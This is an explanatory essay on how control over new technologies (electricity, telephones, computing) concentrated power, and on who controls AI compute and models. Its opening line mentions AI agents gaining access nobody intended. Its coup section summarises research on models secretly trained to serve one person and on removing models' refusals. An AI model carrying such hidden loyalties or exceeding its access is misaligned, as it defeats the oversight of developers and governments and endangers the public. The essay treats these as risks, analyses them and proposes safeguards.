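Some AI agents have gained access that nobody intended, but people can also use AI to gain power on purpose. Early investment might show who is in a position to do so, though "power" can mean several things. Investors own capital, such as shares or data centres, and collect income from it. A firm that controls a bottleneck, something many others need and can't easily replace, can set prices or shut out competitors. Governments, and groups within them, can hold political or military power over people who aren't their customers.

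The people who supply capital often don't get control. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but had about 61 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

### How one firm comes to hold a bottleneck

Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, explain why a general-purpose technology often ends up under one firm's control. Users, programmers and equipment makers all gain from settling on the same design, because an improvement made for one of them then helps the rest. Anyone who later switches alone loses those benefits, so a rival with a better product has to win over many customers at once. The firm that owns the shared design can therefore improve it slowly and charge a lot without losing many customers.

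In business computing, the size of the early competitors did not show which firm would dominate. General Electric, RCA, Siemens and Honeywell all tried to lead, and IBM began as one office-equipment maker among many. Bresnahan and Yin think IBM won largely because its sales staff taught customers how to use an unfamiliar machine and told the company what those customers needed. By the 1970s customers were complaining that IBM was slow to adopt new technology, and smaller firms could not afford its mainframes, but direct challenges to IBM still failed. The most successful challengers, Amdahl and Fujitsu, made machines compatible with IBM's, so IBM kept control of the design.

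Competitors can eventually get around such a bottleneck without help from a court or a government, if three conditions hold:

- Customers' needs differ enough that the dominant product leaves some people unserved.
- Those people will pay enough to keep a rival technology improving.
- The rival technology is similar enough to the dominant one that it can later do the same job.

Computing met all three. Minicomputers first served scientists and then smaller businesses, while engineers bought workstations and hobbyists bought personal computers. By the 1990s, machines that had grown out of these markets could do a large company's work, and IBM's customers eagerly switched. Bresnahan and Yin call this "indirect entry", and it took about fifteen years from the time customers began to complain.

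In 2010 they thought consumer products such as the iPhone and Facebook might weaken Microsoft's hold on office computing in the same way. They were about half right. Phones and web services took over much of what people had done on personal computers, but Windows remained the usual system in offices. Microsoft also became one of the largest cloud companies, a possibility they had warned readers not to rule out.

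### Electricity: control through holding companies

The banker J. P. Morgan was among Edison's early backers. In 1892 he arranged the merger that created General Electric, and Edison lost control of his business. Edison's former secretary, Samuel Insull, left that year to run a small electricity company in Chicago. By 1930 Insull was one of the most powerful people in the industry, and he chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*.

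Insull and his competitors used holding companies, which exist to own controlling stakes in other companies. Suppose that 51 per cent of a company's shares is enough to control it. Someone who owns 51 per cent of a holding company that owns 51 per cent of a utility then controls the utility with only 26 per cent of the capital (0.51 × 0.51). Each additional company in the chain multiplies the share needed by 0.51, so it is 13 per cent for three companies and about 0.1 per cent for ten. Some American utility pyramids had as many as ten layers.

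By 1932 three holding-company groups controlled 45 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, and holding companies together owned more than three-quarters of generating capacity. The holding companies used their wealth to influence newspapers and state and local governments. Most states had utility commissions, but a single state could do little about a company that operated in dozens of them. A forecaster who tracked spending on power stations would have missed this concentration of power, because it came from companies owning shares in other companies.

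Congress passed a law regulating utility holding companies in 1935, about fifty years after Edison's first power station opened. Karst explains in *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)* that the law made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could confine each one to a single region. Under a "death sentence" clause, the government could dissolve a company that did not show within five years that it served an efficient local function. The SEC's staff enforcing the law peaked at 234 people in the 1940s.

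Historians disagree about how unusual the utilities were. Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, in *The great pyramids of America*, find that pyramids were widespread in the American economy of the 1930s, whereas Bank and Cheffins (2010) found them rare outside utilities. Bank and Cheffins also credit the 1935 law, rather than a new tax on dividends between companies, with ending the utility pyramids. If they are right, the government deliberately broke up this concentration of power, rather than competitors finding a way around it.

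But the SEC's own staff later concluded that the law was unnecessarily restrictive and harmed both investors and consumers. Its repeal took effect in February 2006, more than 25 years after the SEC first recommended it (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006, *PUHCA's Gone*).

### Telephones and the internet: who owned the part without a substitute?

Gardiner Hubbard and Thomas Sanders paid for Alexander Graham Bell's experiments in the 1870s. Within a few years a group of Boston investors had taken control of the company, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan took it from them in 1907. By then the company was called AT&T, and independent companies had installed almost half of America's telephones since Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. A forecaster who looked at the number of telephones in 1907 would have expected a close race. But AT&T then bought many of the independents, and it owned a long-distance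 network that they could not match. It served about 80 per cent of American telephones by the early 1980s, and the government broke it up in 1984.

The companies that built the internet's long-distance networks gained no such power, and most went bankrupt in the fibre glut. Their customers could buy capacity from several competing networks, whereas most households could get a telephone line from only one company. The internet's bottlenecks were in the services that people reached over the networks. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and found that it handled 89 per cent of general searches in the United States in 2020.

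The two venture funds that invested $25 million in Google made a fortune but did not gain control, because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept just over half the votes through special shares. Early investment in fibre usually brought neither profit nor control.

### Do countries gain power by leading or by spreading?

Governments also invest in new technologies, often in the hope of overtaking other countries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2024 book in which Ding, a political scientist, compares two theories of how new technologies help a country do this. According to the "leading sector" theory, a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and taking most of its profits. Ding argues instead that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its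 rivals do. This takes many ordinary engineers, so he gives most weight to education and training.

Ding tests the theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain led because mechanisation spread through many trades, helped by mechanics' institutes that taught working people in the evenings. In the second, Germany had excellent chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States became the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and other new industries, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it failed to do so because American firms used computers across more of the economy, helped by the country's many computer science graduates.

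If Ding is right, early investment in a new industry is a poor guide to which country will gain power. The more useful spending went to things like evening classes, which wouldn't appear in records of investment in steam or chemicals.

In the reviews by Drezner and colleagues, Daniel Drezner points out that Ding's theory is of little use in advance unless people can tell which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding replies that patent measures such as Petralia's can help. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which kinds of training work, since otherwise a historian can call any country's training effective once its economy has grown. They also ask whether technology spreads because a country already wants to be powerful. Ding accepts that these questions need more research.

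David Kang's simpler explanation is that Japan had too few people to catch up with the United States. Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output reached 71 per cent. These figures don't fit together, because Ding also says Japan had about half as many people as the United States. At 85 per cent of American output per person, its total output would be only about 43 per cent of America's. The 71 per cent figure probably relies on market exchange rates, which made Japan's economy look larger when the yen was strong. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding allows, at least for total economic size, but it doesn't explain why Japan also failed to catch up in output per person.

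Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. Kang thinks China has a much better chance than Japan had, because China has four times the American population and so could match total American output with a quarter of the output per person. On either view, a country's share of AI investment would not be enough to show how much power it will end up with.

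### How long electricity took to change war

In Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, the same approach is applied to armed forces.

Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power in many small ways at once, and also indirectly, by making the factories that supply the armed forces more productive. They expect both effects to take decades.

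People at the time looked for more dramatic military uses of electricity. Richard Gatling, who invented an early machine gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than almost anyone to bring electricity into the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but ten years later navies could hardly operate without it.

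Ding and Dafoe date the spread of two inventions through different services. The delays in the last column follow from their dates:

| Use | Starting invention | Widespread use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | Radio waves, 1888 | Britain, 1914 | 26 years |
| Radio in air forces | Radio waves, 1888 | Germany, 1938 | 50 years |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Induction motor, 1886 | Half of Britain's battle fleet, 1914 | 28 years |
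| Electrically powered army machine guns | Induction motor, 1886 | United States, 1960s | About 80 years |

The longest delays are exaggerated. Air forces could not have used radio in 1888, because nobody flew an aeroplane until 1903. Armies already had machine guns that worked without electricity, so they had little reason to adopt electric ones quickly. The delay for naval guns is probably too short, since the British navy began firing some guns electrically in the early 1870s, before the motor that Ding and Dafoe count from. The more reliable cases fit a delay of 25 to 40 years.

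Their comparison of Russia with Britain bears more directly on investment. The Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. In 1904 it jammed Japanese radio signals. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans learned Russian marching orders by listening to radio messages. They captured about 100,000 men. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry and became very good at intercepting German signals.

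Russia was poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole difference. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which did not depend on such a broad industry. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best were as good as foreign ones. That makes general backwardness a less likely explanation. The test is imperfect, though, because submarines also used electricity and Russia relied on Germany for some of the submarine engines. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one technology isn't enough to establish a general rule.

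If AI follows the same timetable, they estimate, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. Hacking could be an exception, because an attacker can use a new model the day it becomes available, whereas a navy had to refit its ships to use electricity. AISI's tests show hacking ability rising fast, but nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results don't show how much a model would help in a war.

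### Who controls AI's computers and models?

Capital spending gives a rough idea of who will own AI's computing capacity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion between them in 2026, with shares ranging from 20 per cent for Meta to 30 per cent for Amazon. Some of that money is for other things, such as warehouses, but the spending plans suggest that a few companies will own much of the new capacity and that none of them is far ahead. Capacity is more concentrated by country. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated from a partial list of large computing clusters that the United States had about three-quarters of total capacity and China had 15 per cent.

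Most of the companies that own the computers don't make the best models. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google also owned computing on this scale. Anthropic and OpenAI have rented most of theirs, often from companies that also invest in them or compete with them. A supplier could in principle cut them off, although both have several to choose from.

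The narrowest bottleneck is further up the supply chain, at the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to manufacture most of those chips. In 2012 Intel agreed to buy 15 per cent of ASML and help pay to develop the new machines, while TSMC agreed to buy 5 per cent. Intel had made the larger investment in the right technology, but TSMC began mass production with the machines in 2019 and Intel only in 2023, by which time Intel had lost its lead and was well behind TSMC.

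Models are a weaker bottleneck because competitors catch up quickly. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American downloadable model was about six months behind. Downloadable models also fit Bresnahan and Yin's account of indirect entry, since they can serve people whom the leading companies exclude or charge too much.

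A three-month lag may matter more than it seems to. Developers have stronger models that they have not released, so their own staff are further ahead than the comparison of released models shows. A lag also matters more when progress is faster. If an ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for the length of hacking tasks, a three-month lead multiplies it by 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.6. If AI sped up research until the ability doubled every month, the same lead would multiply it by eight. Someone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it, and a company with a thousand times as many chips can run roughly a thousand times as many copies.

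### Could a small group seize power with AI?

People who seize or keep power by force have always needed many others to help them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

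*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that openly obey one leader. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and it could keep serving them after governments and armies adopted it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

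The number of helpers a coup needs affects its chance of success. Suppose it needs 20 officers, each with an 80 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. If AI can replace 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Real officers watch one another and tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so the true chances could be higher or lower. Needing fewer helpers also means fewer people who might expose the plot.

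One reply is that rivals will have similar AI. This is fairly convincing if a company tries to take over with a slightly better model, since others would have something comparable within months. It is much less convincing if the plotters already run a government, because a citizen with a downloaded model, however good, doesn't command the army's drones.

Another reply is that armed forces change slowly. Ding and Dafoe's history supports this, and most soldiers and police officers are still human. But a coup doesn't require a fully automated army, and might need only enough loyal machines to hold a capital city for a few days.

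Developers can also train models to refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. The people who control the training could remove these refusals, so they protect better against outsiders and ordinary customers. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check models for hidden loyalties and that no single person control the most powerful systems. Sharing the best models more widely would also help, but it would let more people use them for hacking.

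Leaders who already hold office therefore probably pose the greatest risk, because they start with legal authority and weapons. They don't need to have invested in AI early, or at all.

### What would give warning?

The amount spent on data centres shows years ahead who could run very large numbers of AI agents, so it is useful for deciding whom to watch. It would reveal little about who plans to help someone seize power, because a company with that plan and one that obeys the law would both want large data centres.

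Government contracts are more specific evidence than investment totals. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of what the four largest spenders planned to spend in 2026, too little to notice in an investment total, but their terms matter far more than their size. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the department fell out publicly because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders could learn more about who might gain power over whom from that dispute than from any figure for capital spending.

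Access rights can also give warning. An outsider would want to know who can use a developer's unreleased models, whether the company records this use, and whether anyone can obtain a version without the usual refusals. For systems already in use, the outsider would want to know who can change their instructions. If one official can redirect every AI agent in a ministry without a second person's approval, there is a danger even if that official has no bad intentions yet.

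Even a good warning sign would usually be a false alarm. To use invented numbers, suppose that one government in a thousand is preparing to misuse AI in this way, that half of those put their AI systems under one person's sole control, and that 5 per cent of the others do so for innocent reasons. Finding such control would raise the probability of planned misuse from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. A result like this would justify an inspection but not an accusation. Requiring a second person's approval would take little enough effort to be worthwhile even if the official in control turned out to be harmless.

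Investigators faced a similar problem with the utility pyramids. In 1928 the Federal Trade Commission, which could demand records from private companies, began gathering evidence of which holding companies owned which utilities. Its findings helped bring about the 1935 law. Outsiders tracking AI in armies and intelligence agencies have a harder task, because the contracts and access lists that would give the earliest warning are often secret.
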